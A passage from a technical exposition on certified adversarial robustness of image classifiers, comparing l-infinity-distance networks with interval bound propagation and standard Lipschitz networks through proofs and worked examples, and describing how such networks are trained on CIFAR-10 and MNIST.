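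Zhang and colleagues point out that the bound does not depend on the input dimension d, whereas bounds for Lipschitz functions in general shrink only like n^(−1/d). This factor is about 0.996 for CIFAR-10, so the general bounds are useless as well. But the theorem only covers networks at least as wide as the input, so its bound still depends on the dimension indirectly, through W. Even a single layer of width 3,072 gives a penalty above 42,000 on CIFAR-10. Refining the proof would not be enough, because the trained network has about 121 million weights, or some 2,400 for every training image, and any bound that grows with the number of weights fails at that ratio.

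The bound is still useful qualitatively. For a fixed network size, it tightens as the training margins grow, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as their reason for training with a loss that rewards large margins. Experiments are needed to determine how well an ℓ∞-distance net classifies new images.

### The claimed advantage over interval bound propagation

Zhang and colleagues concluded that ℓ∞-distance nets have "a fundamental advantage" over conventional networks certified with IBP. They compared their theorem with one from *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) about the three points −2, 0 and 2 used above, with the same labels. They summarized that theorem as showing that IBP cannot certify all three points at radius r for any conventional network.

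Mirman and colleagues proved something narrower. They asked for one ReLU network whose three predictions IBP can certify at every radius below 1, and they showed that no such network exists, whatever its size or layout. Their theorem does not exclude a network for any one radius below 1, and such networks are easy to find. For radius 0.9, two ReLUs are enough:

f(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(5(x − 0.9)) − ReLU(5(−x − 0.9)),

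where a positive value means class B and a negative value class A. For x between −0.9 and 0.9 both ReLUs are exactly zero, so IBP finds f = 0.5. For x between 1.1 and 2.9 the first ReLU is at least 1 and the second is zero, so IBP finds f ≤ −0.5. The case of −2 is the mirror image. IBP certifies all three points.

The same network also shows where the theorem applies. Its true decision boundaries are at −1 and 1, so its predictions are correct at every radius below 1. At radius 0.95, each ReLU can reach 0.25 somewhere between −0.95 and 0.95. IBP subtracts both maxima and gets a lower bound of 0, which is not enough to certify class B. But the two ReLUs are never active together, so f never falls below 0.25 on this interval. Moving the thresholds from 0.9 to 0.99 and raising the slopes from 5 to 50 increases the radius at which IBP fails to 0.995. Some gap below 1 always remains, and the slopes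 must grow without limit as it shrinks toward zero.

The proof that it always remains follows quickly from one lemma. If a network classifies the three points correctly at every radius below 1, then f(−1) = f(1) = 0 by continuity. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network gives two inputs the same value, the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between those inputs include that value. So the IBP bounds for some interval inside (−1, 1) include 0, and IBP fails at the corresponding radius. In the example, this interval runs from −0.95 to 0.95.

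Baader, Mirman and Vechev had earlier proved a positive result in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019). For every continuous function f on a bounded closed set and every tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box of inputs. Their construction cuts the range of f into thin horizontal slices and approximates each slice with bumps that equal 1 on a small box and 0 just outside it. IBP keeps every slice between 0 and its full height, and it is exact for slices well below the minimum or well above the maximum of f on the input box, so only the few slices close to the minimum and maximum can introduce error.

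The two theorems are compatible because Baader and colleagues allow a tolerance δ and a different network for each δ, while Mirman and colleagues require one network for all radii. In the three-point example, the true minimum of f approaches 0 as the radius approaches 1, so it eventually falls below any fixed δ.

The positive theorem, applied to the nearest-neighbour classifier, counters the claim of a fundamental advantage. For any radius ε below r, the score of the correct class exceeds the others by more than 2(r − ε) throughout the cube of radius ε around every training image. A ReLU network that approximates these scores with a tolerance smaller than r − ε keeps the correct class on top, and IBP can prove it. So for every radius below r, there is an ordinary ReLU network with an IBP-certified accuracy of 100% on the training set. The standard radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are all below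 r.

Baader and colleagues do not bound the size of their network, whose slices and bumps need a fine grid over all inputs. The two-ReLU network above generalises to a smaller construction. For each training image, 2d ReLUs measure how far each coordinate lies outside the allowed range around that image. Another ReLU is applied to 1 − S/(2(r − ε)), where S is the sum of these excesses. Its output is 1 on the whole cube around its own image and 0 on the cubes around all images of other classes, and IBP computes both values exactly. The score of a class is the sum of these outputs over its images. This network has two hidden layers and about 2dn input weights, compared with dn for the ℓ∞-distance net. So at any fixed radius below r, the ℓ∞-distance net has no great advantage in size either.

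ℓ∞-distance nets do differ from ReLU networks in some ways. One ℓ∞-distance net covers all radii up to the limit, without slopes that grow as the radius approaches it. The two also differ at small depth. Mirman and colleagues consider points on a line, 2 apart, with alternating labels. They prove that, at a fixed radius α ≤ 1, IBP cannot certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points for any ReLU network with a single hidden layer. For α = 0.3, this rules out 12 or more points. A ReLU network adds up slopes from left to right, and IBP adds up their absolute values, so the bounds become too wide at one end or the other. An ℓ∞-distance net with one hidden layer handles any number of such points. For ReLU networks, a second hidden layer removes the restriction, as in the construction above.

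The impossibility theorem also depends more on the activation function than on the choice between IBP and a Lipschitz certificate. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems extend to bounded activations that never decrease, but not to activations such as the absolute value. The function 1 − |x| classifies the three points correctly, and IBP certifies it at every radius below 1 because it computes the exact range of |x| over an interval. The ℓ∞-distance neuron uses an absolute value. In preliminary experiments, however, Mirman and colleagues found that replacing the ReLU with activations like the absolute value did not make networks easier to train or certify.

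## Why bounded linear layers fail under ℓ∞ and order statistics do not

The most direct way to make a network 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞ is to keep its ordinary layers and limit their weights. Each layer computes

h = σ(Wx + b), where the absolute weights in every row of W sum to at most 1.

The activation σ acts on each unit separately and is 1-Lipschitz, like the ReLU or the absolute value. Zhang and colleagues call a network of this kind a standard Lipschitz network. The margin certificate applies to it as it does to an ℓ∞-distance net. They proved in the SortNet paper that these networks have a severe weakness, regardless of their width, depth and activation functions.

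### Two impossibility theorems

The theorems use Boolean datasets, in which each input is a vector of d zeros and ones and each label is 0 or 1. Any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so the nearest-neighbour classifier from the previous section certifies every point at any radius below 1/2, and no classifier can do better. The labels come from a symmetric Boolean function, which depends only on how many entries of the input are 1. Examples are OR (at least one entry is 1), AND (all entries are 1) and XOR (an odd number of entries are 1).

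For every non-constant symmetric Boolean function, Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify all points at a radius larger than 1/(2d).

Their other theorem concerns order statistics, the k-th largest of d numbers, including the maximum (k = 1) and the minimum (k = d). For inputs between 0 and 1 and d ≥ 2, every standard Lipschitz network differs from the k-th largest input by at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) at some point. Always outputting 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2, so even the best network is barely better when d is large.

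| Number of inputs d | Best certified radius of a standard Lipschitz network | Best certified radius of any 1-Lipschitz network | Smallest possible worst-case error for the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 784 | 0.00064 | 0.5 | 0.4994 |

For an MNIST image, which has 784 inputs, the best certified radius is about a sixth of one of the 255 grey steps. The smaller of the two MNIST test radii, 0.1, is 157 times the certified radius.

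### The proof for logical OR

The OR dataset consists of the zero vector, labeled 0, and the d vectors e₁, …, e_d, labeled 1, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The proof adds up how much a unit's value changes from the zero vector to each e_i.

1. **First layer.** Moving from 0 to e_i changes a weighted sum by w_i, so the unit's value changes by at most |w_i|. Over all d moves, the changes add up to at most |w₁| + … + |w_d|, which is at most 1.
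2. **Later layers.** Take a unit with weight v_k on unit k of the layer below. In each move its value changes by at most the sum over k of |v_k| times the change in unit k. The changes in unit k total at most 1 over the d moves, so the changes in the new unit total at most |v₁| + |v₂| + …, which is again at most 1.
3. **Output.** The d changes in an output also total at most 1, so at least one of them is no larger than 1/d.

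For the approximation bound, let f be the network's single output and let e_i be a point where f differs from f(0) by at most 1/d. The maximum of the inputs is 0 at the zero vector and 1 at e_i. The network's errors at these two points therefore sum to at least 1 − 1/d, so the larger is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d).

A classifier has two scores, f₀ and f₁. The changes in each total at most 1, so the changes in both together total at most 2, and for some e_i the combined change is at most 2/d. The margin at the zero vector is f₀(0) − f₁(0), and the margin at e_i is f₁(e_i) − f₀(e_i). Their sum is

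[f₀(0) − f₀(e_i)] + [f₁(e_i) − f₁(0)] ≤ 2/d.

The smaller margin is at most 1/d, so the certified radius at that point is at most 1/(2d).

The general proof has the same structure. Any non-constant symmetric function changes value when the number of ones goes from q to q + 1, for some q. Zhang and colleagues take all pairs of vectors with q and q + 1 ones that differ in a single position. By symmetry, each position accounts for 1/d of the pairs, so the average change in an output is again at most 1/d. For OR, q is 0 and the pairs are the d moves above. For the majority function, which is 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1, the number of points in this construction grows exponentially with d. A variant of the proof needs at most d + 1 points for any symmetric function, but it shows only that the certified radius is at most 1/d.

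Both bounds are tight, and for OR, the average of the inputs shifted by a constant attains them. The function average + 1/2 − 1/(2d) is always within 1/2 − 1/(2d) of the maximum. With two inputs it gives 0.25 at (0, 0), 0.75 at (1, 0) and 1.25 at (1, 1), where the maximum is 0, 1 and 1 respectively. For classification, the scores f₁ = average − 1/(2d) and f₀ = −f₁ give every point of the OR dataset a margin of exactly 1/d.

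### Small certificates, robust predictions

The 1/(2d) bound limits the margin certificate. The predictions themselves can be far more robust. Consider the standard Lipschitz network

f₁(x) = (1/d) · [ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) + … + ReLU(x_d − 0.5)] − 0.01/d, with f₀ = −f₁.

If every input moves by less than 0.49 from the zero vector, every ReLU stays at zero, so f₁ is negative and the prediction is 0. Under the same perturbation of e_i, input i stays above 0.51, so its ReLU alone exceeds 0.01 and the prediction is 1. The classifier is therefore correct at every radius below 0.49, for any d. But the margin at the zero vector is only 0.02/d, which for 784 inputs certifies a radius of about 0.000013. Interval bound propagation on the same network certifies the predictions at every radius below 0.49.

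Dividing each layer's weights by the layer's largest row sum and rescaling the biases to match turns any ReLU network into a standard Lipschitz network. This shrinks the scores without moving the decision boundary. The theorem therefore rules out a useful certificate from the margin and the row sums alone, but it doesn't limit how robust a ReLU network can be. Zhang and colleagues expect that a more careful bound on the Lipschitz constant could let ordinary networks avoid this limit, though certification would be less efficient.

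### Why the maximum escapes the argument

Suppose all d inputs are 0. Raising any one of them to 1 raises their maximum by 1, so the changes from raising each input separately total d. Raising all the inputs together also raises the maximum by only 1, and the maximum is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞. A weighted sum that rose by 1 for each input separately would rise by d when all of them rose together, because the effects of its inputs add. The Lipschitz condition therefore limits the total of the separate changes for a weighted sum, but only the size of each change for the maximum.

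An activation function cannot supply this behaviour, because it receives only a single number, the weighted sum of the inputs. This explanation corrects an earlier one in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018), which traced the weakness of these networks to activations that shrink gradients. The gradient cannot grow as it passes back through 1-Lipschitz layers, so a network can have slope 1 everywhere only if every layer preserves the gradient's size. The ReLU does this only for positive units. The paper proved that if the weights are limited under the ℓ2 norm and the activations never decrease, a network with slope 1 almost everywhere must be linear.

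The OR proof holds for every 1-Lipschitz activation, including the absolute value, which preserves gradients because its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Loss of gradient therefore cannot fully explain the failure, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the weighted sums. Their theorem also settles a question that Neumayer and colleagues left open in 2022 after showing that a suitable activation suffices for functions of one input. With two or more inputs, no activation suffices. For d = 1 the bound on the approximation error is zero, so the two results agree.

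### Order statistics as continuous logic

On a vector of zeros and ones, the k-th largest entry is 1 exactly when at least k entries are 1. For (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), the second largest entry is 1 and the third largest is 0. This order statistic therefore extends the Boolean threshold function "at least k of the inputs are 1" to all real inputs. OR is the case k = 1, AND is k = d, and majority is k = d/2, rounded up.

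Threshold functions are also the only symmetric Boolean functions whose value never falls when an input changes from 0 to 1. There are d + 2 of them, including the two constant functions.

The k-th largest value of a set of inputs is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞. If each input changes by at most ε, the k largest inputs each fall by at most ε, so the k-th largest value also falls by at most ε. The same argument in reverse shows that it rises by at most ε. A network that can compute order statistics can therefore evaluate "at least k" rules with the full certified radius of 1/2, whereas a standard Lipschitz network has to approximate them with an average.

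### GroupSort and MaxMin

Anil and colleagues had already used sorting in Lipschitz networks. Their activation, GroupSort, divides the outputs of an affine layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, because it returns the larger and the smaller value of each pair, so (3, 5, 2, −1) becomes (5, 3, 2, −1). With the whole layer in one group it is called FullSort. Every output is an order statistic of its group, so GroupSort is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞. It also preserves the size of the gradient, because sorting only rearranges values.

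MaxMin, for example, can compute the absolute value. The affine layer produces x and −x, and MaxMin returns |x| and −|x|. Huster and colleagues showed in 2018 that standard Lipschitz networks with ReLUs cannot do this.

Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks whose weight matrix rows satisfy the ℓ∞ weight limit can approximate, to within any positive error, every function that is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞ on a closed and bounded set.

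1. For any two points x and y, a single affine unit can match g at both. It puts its weight on the coordinate in which x and y differ most. The slope it needs is at most 1, because g is 1-Lipschitz.
2. The maximum or minimum of two MaxMin networks is again a MaxMin network. The two run side by side, so no row contains weights from both and no row sum grows, and a final MaxMin compares their outputs.
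3. Fix x and take the unit from step 1 for every y. Each unit is below g + η in some region around its own y, and finitely many of these regions cover the whole set. The minimum of the corresponding units is below g + η everywhere and still equals g at x.
4. The function from step 3 is above g − η in a region around x. The maximum of finitely many such functions, for different x, is within η of g everywhere.

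Later papers build on this theorem. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) examines which piecewise linear functions can be represented by networks that sort in groups of two. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) uses the theorem to construct networks that approximate every Lipschitz function that never decreases in chosen inputs. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a universality result for 1-Lipschitz residual networks (which add each layer's output to its input) with sorting activations and a hidden width of d + 3.

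Unlike an ℓ∞-distance neuron, a GroupSort network is 1-Lipschitz only while the absolute weights in each row sum to at most 1, and gradient descent can break this limit. Anil and colleagues therefore replace each row, after every update, with the closest row that satisfies the limit. The procedure sorts the absolute weights, computes a common amount to subtract from all of them, and sets to zero any that would become negative. For example, the row (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) has an absolute sum of 1.4, and subtracting 0.15 from each absolute weight turns it into (0.65, −0.35, 0). The projection thus tends to remove small weights.

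The MaxMin network tested for robustness on MNIST was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Zhang and colleagues list it with 97.0% clean accuracy and a certified accuracy of 79.0% at ε = 0.1 but only 2.0% at ε = 0.3. Its PGD accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 34.0%, so most of its predictions were fragile at that radius, and a tighter certificate could not have raised its certified accuracy above 34.0%. The first ℓ∞-distance net certified more than 92% at the same radius.

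Zhang and colleagues take the 2.0% as a sign that shallow MaxMin networks cannot represent enough functions. The training objective is probably also responsible. Anil and colleagues used a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches a target, and their largest target was 0.3K for a network with Lipschitz constant K. A margin of 0.3K certifies a radius of only 0.15. Certifying a radius of 0.3 takes a margin above 0.6K, but the loss did not reward margins above 0.3K.

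Their stated condition for robustness at radius ε, a margin above Kε/2, is too weak by a factor of four. Suppose the two scores are Kx and −Kx. At x = 0.1 the margin is 0.2K, so the condition would guarantee robustness at every radius below 0.4, but lowering x by 0.1 makes the classes tie.

### MaxMin networks have to be deep

MaxMin compares only two values at a time, and the OR proof can be adapted to it. The maximum of two weighted sums changes by at most the two sums' changes added together. Over the d moves, the changes in a unit can therefore total 2 after one MaxMin layer, 4 after two, and 2^(M−1) in a network of M layers, where the last layer has no activation. The worst-case error for any order statistic is then at least 1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d. For 784 inputs, this gives:

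| Layers M | Limit on the total change | Smallest possible worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.495 |
| 8 | 128 | 0.418 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.173 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 0 |

Eleven layers are enough to compute the maximum, because ten rounds of pairwise comparisons can handle up to 1,024 values. The MNIST network of Anil and colleagues had four layers. By the same reasoning, a four-layer MaxMin network can have a certified radius of at most 8/(2 × 784), or about 0.005, on the OR dataset.

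An experiment by Anil and colleagues shows a similar dependence on depth under ℓ2. They trained networks on a task where the best possible score is 1, and reaching it requires the network to represent a cone, the distance from a fixed point. With 512-dimensional inputs, MaxMin networks scored 0.72 at depth 3 and 0.88 at depth 7. ReLU networks scored 0.46 and 0.49 at those depths, and FullSort networks scored 1.00 at both.

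Representing every Boolean function takes much more depth than computing a maximum. Zhang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network that represents a Boolean function can be rewritten, with the same width and depth, so that each row of its weight matrices has at most one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a network is a circuit of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates. With M layers and one output, it has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates. Shannon showed that most Boolean functions of d variables need on the order of 2^d/d gates, so M has to grow in proportion to d. For 784 inputs, this means roughly 770 layers. The universality theorem for MaxMin therefore depends on unlimited depth.

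A two-layer ℓ∞-distance net can represent every Boolean function. An OR is the maximum of its inputs, with 1 − x in place of x for each negated input, so one neuron can compute it in the same way as the maxima in the second section. For inputs of 0 or 1, the neuron can use a bias of −1 and weights of −1 for each unnegated input in the OR, 2 for each negated input, and 1/2 for each input left out. Every Boolean function is an OR of ANDs, and each AND is the negation of an OR of negated inputs. The hidden neurons can compute these inner ORs, and the output neuron can take the OR of their negated outputs.

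XOR of two inputs needs two hidden neurons, with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and an output neuron with weights (2, 2). All three biases are −1.

| Input | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two layers also suffice to approximate every other 1-Lipschitz function. The previous section approximated a function f by the maximum of f(z) − ‖x − z‖∞ over grid points z. For each z, one hidden neuron can compute ‖x − z‖∞. An output neuron with weights C + f(z) and bias −C, for a large constant C, then returns this maximum. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) noted that nobody had yet proved this approximation result for any type of network of fixed depth.

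The comparison of depths leaves out width. A two-layer ℓ∞-distance net needs one hidden neuron for each AND, and the construction by Zhang and colleagues uses about 10^234 hidden neurons for the median of 784 inputs. With more layers, the network can sort its inputs step by step, which reduces this to a manageable number. But extra layers don't help enough for Boolean functions in general. The previous section's bound on how many points an ℓ∞-distance net can label in every possible way implies that, for a network with L layers of width W to represent all of these functions, L·W² must grow roughly as fast as 2^(d/2).

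### From Boolean datasets to images

Zhang and colleagues argue that their theorem makes the poor results of standard Lipschitz networks on MNIST unsurprising, since MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. The analogy is loose because the vectors in the OR dataset differ from the zero vector in a single position, whereas two different digits usually differ in many pixels. If two classes differ by 1 in the same 100 pixels, the signed average of those pixels, with signs chosen to match the differences, also changes by 1, and a standard Lipschitz network can certify both classes at a radius of almost 1/2. For any set of image pairs, the proof shows that the total change in an output is at most the largest total change in any one pixel. This limit is severe only if each pair differs in few pixels and those pixels vary from pair to pair.

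The theorem also concerns the worst point in a dataset, while certified accuracy is the share of points certified. On the OR dataset with 784 inputs, a standard Lipschitz network that certifies the zero vector at radius 0.1 can certify at most four of the 784 vectors e_i. For each e_i it certifies, its two scores must change by more than 0.4 combined between the zero vector and e_i, and these changes sum to at most 2 over all the e_i. But a network that always predicts 1 gets only the zero vector wrong, so its certified accuracy is 99.9% at any radius.

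Zhang and colleagues show that the approximation error is at least 1/20 throughout some cube with a side of at least 0.1. With 784 inputs, a cube of side 0.1 fills 10^(−784) of the space of possible images, so this bound does not imply an error on any actual image.

The results are also specific to ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, a weighted sum can change by 1/√d in each of the d moves. For 784 inputs, that is 1/28, compared with 1/784 under ℓ∞. MaxMin and the absolute value are equally expressive under ℓ2, and Zhang and colleagues note that such networks appear expressive enough in practice, although nobody had proved that they can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

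Gradient descent may not find a good classifier even when a network can represent one. FullSort has none of the depth limits of MaxMin, but in Anil and colleagues' MNIST tests, a FullSort network with weights constrained under ℓ∞ misclassified 4.88% of the unperturbed test images, compared with 2.28% for MaxMin and 2.25% for ReLU. Deep MaxMin networks are also hard to train, which is why earlier work stopped at four layers. ℓ∞-distance nets avoid the theoretical limits with only two layers, but ordinary training methods work badly on them too.

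## How ℓ∞-distance networks are trained

Gradient descent trains a network by computing how a small change in each weight would affect a loss function, which measures the network's error, and then adjusting every weight slightly to lower the loss. Plain gradient descent gave the six-layer ℓ∞-distance net a clean accuracy of 28.21% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 7.02% at ε = 8/255. In the paper that introduced the ℓ∞-distance neuron, Zhang and colleagues raised the same network's certified accuracy to 33.30% with four changes to the training: ℓp relaxation, mean-shift normalization, identity-map initialization and ℓp weight decay.

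### Why direct training stalls

The neuron from the second section had weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and input (0.6, 0.4, 0.7), so its inputs and weights differed by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. A small increase in the first weight lowers the output by the same amount. Small changes to the other two weights have no effect, because their differences are not the largest. The gradient with respect to the weights is therefore (−1, 0, 0). For a dot product, the gradient would be the input, (0.6, 0.4, 0.7), and a gradient step would change all three weights.

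The gradient is also valid only over a short distance. Once the first weight has risen by 0.2, its difference equals the third weight's, and raising the first weight further does not lower the output.

The sparsity gets worse in a network with several layers. Backpropagation carries gradients from the loss back to the first layer, and each ℓ∞-distance neuron passes its gradient to only one unit in the layer below. Zhang and colleagues used the hinge loss, which depends only on the margin. The margin depends on two scores, so each training image gives a gradient to at most two weights per layer. In the six-layer network, that is at most 12 of 121 million weights.

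One epoch, a full pass through the 50,000 training images, can therefore update at most 600,000 weights, or 0.5% of the total. This limit applies to a network without the normalization described below, which links the images in a batch. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in an epoch when they trained the network directly from random weights.

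AdderNet, which uses ℓ1 distances, has a different training problem. An ℓ1 distance adds up all the absolute differences, so its gradient has an entry of 1 or −1 for every weight. AdderNet's training method changes the backward pass and gives each layer its own learning rate, but neither change addresses the sparsity of the ℓ∞ distance's gradient, which has only one non-zero entry.

### ℓp relaxation

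The ℓp distance between x and w is

‖x − w‖_p = (|x₁ − w₁|^p + … + |x_d − w_d|^p)^(1/p).

It approaches the ℓ∞ distance as p grows. For finite p, its derivative with respect to weight w_i is

−sign(x_i − w_i) · (|x_i − w_i| / ‖x − w‖_p)^(p−1),

which is non-zero whenever x_i differs from w_i. Training with ℓp distances therefore gives every weight some gradient. The power p − 1 determines how strongly the gradient favours the largest differences.

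Suppose a neuron has four inputs, and their differences from the weights are 0.40, 0.36, 0.20 and 0.04. The size of the gradient for each weight depends on p as follows:

| p | Distance | Weight with difference 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.695 | 0.626 | 0.348 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 0.418 | 0.729 | 0.349 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
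| 32 | 0.400 | 0.968 | 0.037 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ∞ | 0.400 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros at finite p are rounded from tiny positive values. At p = 8 the gradient already concentrates on the two largest differences. Even at p = 1,000 it can spread over several weights if their differences are nearly equal. For example, a weight whose difference is 0.1% below the largest gets about 37% of the largest gradient.

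Zhang and colleagues replace every ℓ∞ distance in the network with an ℓp distance and change p in three phases.

1. They keep p at 8 for the first epochs (100 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on MNIST).
2. They raise p exponentially from 8 to 1,000 over 650 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 300 on MNIST.
3. They set p to infinity for the last 50 epochs, so that the network they finally test consists of true ℓ∞-distance neurons.

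On CIFAR-10, p doubles about every 93 epochs in the second phase and reaches about 89 halfway through it. The learning rate stays at 0.02 in the first phase and then falls to nearly zero along a cosine curve.

The final switch of p from 1,000 to infinity changes the outputs very little. With 5,120 inputs, an ℓp distance can be up to 5,120^(1/p) times the ℓ∞ distance, a factor of 2.9 at p = 8 but only 1.009 at p = 1,000. The Lipschitz constant of each relaxed layer includes the same factor, so the network is not 1-Lipschitz until p is infinite, which interferes with the loss function for most of the training.

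Raising p more slowly helped a little. In the follow-up, with a better loss function, Zhang and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 39.61% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 650 epochs in the second phase and 40.06% with 1,150. But when they extended this training to 3,000 epochs for a comparison with SortNet, the certified accuracy stayed the same or fell, possibly because of overfitting.

### Adjusting the optimizer to tiny gradients

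The relaxation's gradients are never zero, but they soon become extremely small. In the example above, the weight with difference 0.20 has a gradient of about 4.5 × 10^(−10) at p = 32, less than a billionth of the largest one. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, so it would hardly move this weight.

Adam, the optimizer used in all three papers, rescales the steps. For each weight it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and changes the weight by

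learning rate × m / (√v + c),

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (The papers call it ε, the symbol used here for the perturbation radius.) If a weight's gradient stays the same, m and √v have the same size, and the step is close to the full learning rate however small the gradient is, as long as c is smaller still.

With the usual c of 10^(−8), which is much larger than the gradient in the example, Adam would move the weight by about 4% of the learning rate. With c = 10^(−10), the value Zhang and colleagues use, it would move the weight by about 82% of the learning rate. They report that a larger c severely weakens the updates and gives worse results, while 10^(−11) and 10^(−12) work as well as 10^(−10).

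They also make Adam average squared gradients over fewer steps. The standard setting, β₂ = 0.999, averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps, or ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 512 images. Because p rises throughout the second phase, gradients from ten epochs ago come from a noticeably different network. Zhang and colleagues set β₂ to 0.99, which averages over about one epoch. Values of 0.98 and 0.995 still gave a certified accuracy of about 39.5%.

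### Mean-shift normalization

Without a bias, the output of an ℓ∞-distance neuron is never negative. If the weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as is common at the start of training, the outputs are also far from zero. For an input of all zeros, the output is the largest absolute weight, which Zhang and colleagues estimate as

√(2 log d)

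for d inputs. This is about 4 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

The second layer's inputs are all close to 4, and the layer adds about 4 again because the largest difference now comes from a very negative weight. The outputs therefore rise roughly linearly with depth and reach about 20 after five layers. This offset is large compared with the variation between images. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a unit's output can differ by at most 1 between any two images, because the network is 1-Lipschitz.

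The offset also removes the benefit of depth. When every input is above every weight, each difference x_i − w_i is positive, so the absolute value has no effect and the neuron computes max(x_i − w_i). This is a max-plus neuron, and several max-plus layers in a row are equivalent to one, as shown in the second section. At random initialization, all layers above the first would therefore be equivalent to a single layer.

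Batch normalization would bring the outputs back to a standard range, but dividing each output by its standard deviation would invalidate the certificate. A first-layer unit whose outputs differ by at most 1 between images has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the division would at least double the unit's Lipschitz constant. A learned rescaling afterward could increase the constant further.

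Zhang and colleagues therefore only subtract each unit's mean over the current batch of images, after every layer except the last. Since the subtracted mean acts as a bias, they remove the separate bias parameters from these layers. At test time they use a running average of the means from training. Because SortNet's training leaves out random units at each step, they instead compute its means after training, in one pass over the whole training set.

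### Identity-map initialization

A deeper ℓ∞-distance net can fit the training images at least as well as a shallower one, because its extra layers can copy their inputs. If it fits them worse, the optimizer has failed to find a solution that exists. Zhang and colleagues found that deeper nets fit the CIFAR-10 training images worse when training started from random Gaussian weights, even with the relaxation and normalization. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

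| Start | Images | 5 layers | 6 layers | 7 layers | 8 layers | 9 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | training | 63.01 | 63.46 | 63.82 | 63.46 | 61.57 | 58.72 |
| Gaussian | test | 55.76 | 55.85 | 56.77 | 56.72 | 55.94 | 55.04 |
| Identity | training | 65.93 | 65.51 | 66.58 | 67.11 | 67.52 | 68.84 |
| Identity | test | 56.56 | 56.80 | 57.06 | 56.64 | 57.01 | 57.18 |

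With Gaussian initialization, training accuracy peaks at seven layers and is five percentage points lower at ten. Ordinary networks also trained worse beyond a certain depth until residual networks made it easy for a layer to pass its input on unchanged. An ℓ∞-distance layer can do this too if it is initialized to copy its input.

To set this up, Zhang and colleagues draw all weights from the Gaussian distribution and then set the weight between unit j of one layer and unit j of the next to −10. If the inputs are small, unit j of the next layer outputs x_j + 10, as in the copy operation from the second section. Here the mean-shift normalization removes the 10.

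The copy is nearly exact even while p is 8. For inputs near zero, the 5,119 other weights only raise the output from 10 to about 10.007, and the output changes by about 0.995 for each unit of change in x_j.

This works only between layers of equal width. In the CIFAR-10 network these are the second to fifth layers, so the six-layer network initially computes almost the same function as a two-layer one. Training can then gradually make use of the additional layers.

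Identity-map initialization solves the optimization problem in deep networks. With it, training accuracy rises almost steadily with depth, from 65.93% at five layers to 68.84% at ten. Test accuracy rises by only 0.6 points from five layers to ten, and the initialization adds about one point of test accuracy for the six-layer network that Zhang and colleagues use.

### ℓp weight decay

Standard weight decay subtracts a fixed fraction of each weight at each step, which usually helps an ordinary network generalize. It is equivalent to adding the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights to the loss. This suits dot products because |w·x| is at most ‖w‖₂ · ‖x‖₂, so a smaller ℓ2 norm limits the size of the output.

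For an ℓ∞ distance, the corresponding limit is

‖x − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖∞ + ‖w‖∞,

which depends on the largest absolute weight. The ℓ2 norm is a poor guide to it. For 5,120 random Gaussian weights, the ℓ2 norm is about 72 and the largest absolute weight about 4. A weight of zero also has a different meaning here. In a dot product it disconnects the input, while in an ℓ∞-distance neuron it compares the input with zero.

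Zhang and colleagues therefore penalize the squared ℓp norm of the weights, with the same p as in the relaxed neurons. Each weight changes by

Δw_i = −λ · (|w_i| / ‖w‖_p)^(p−2) · w_i,

where λ sets the strength of the decay and is 0.005 in their experiments. At p = 2 the fraction has exponent zero, and the formula becomes ordinary weight decay. As p grows, the decay concentrates on the largest weight.

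The weights (−10, 1, 0.5, 0.1) are similar to those of a copying neuron. Ordinary decay shrinks all four by the same proportion. Under ℓp decay with p = 8, the second weight shrinks, in proportion to its size, at one millionth of the rate of the first, because (1/10)^6 = 10^(−6). In a network that starts with copying neurons, ℓp decay therefore shrinks almost only the weights of −10 at first.

### The ablation on CIFAR-10

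Zhang and colleagues trained the six-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of the remedies to measure their effects. They tested each version against a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255.

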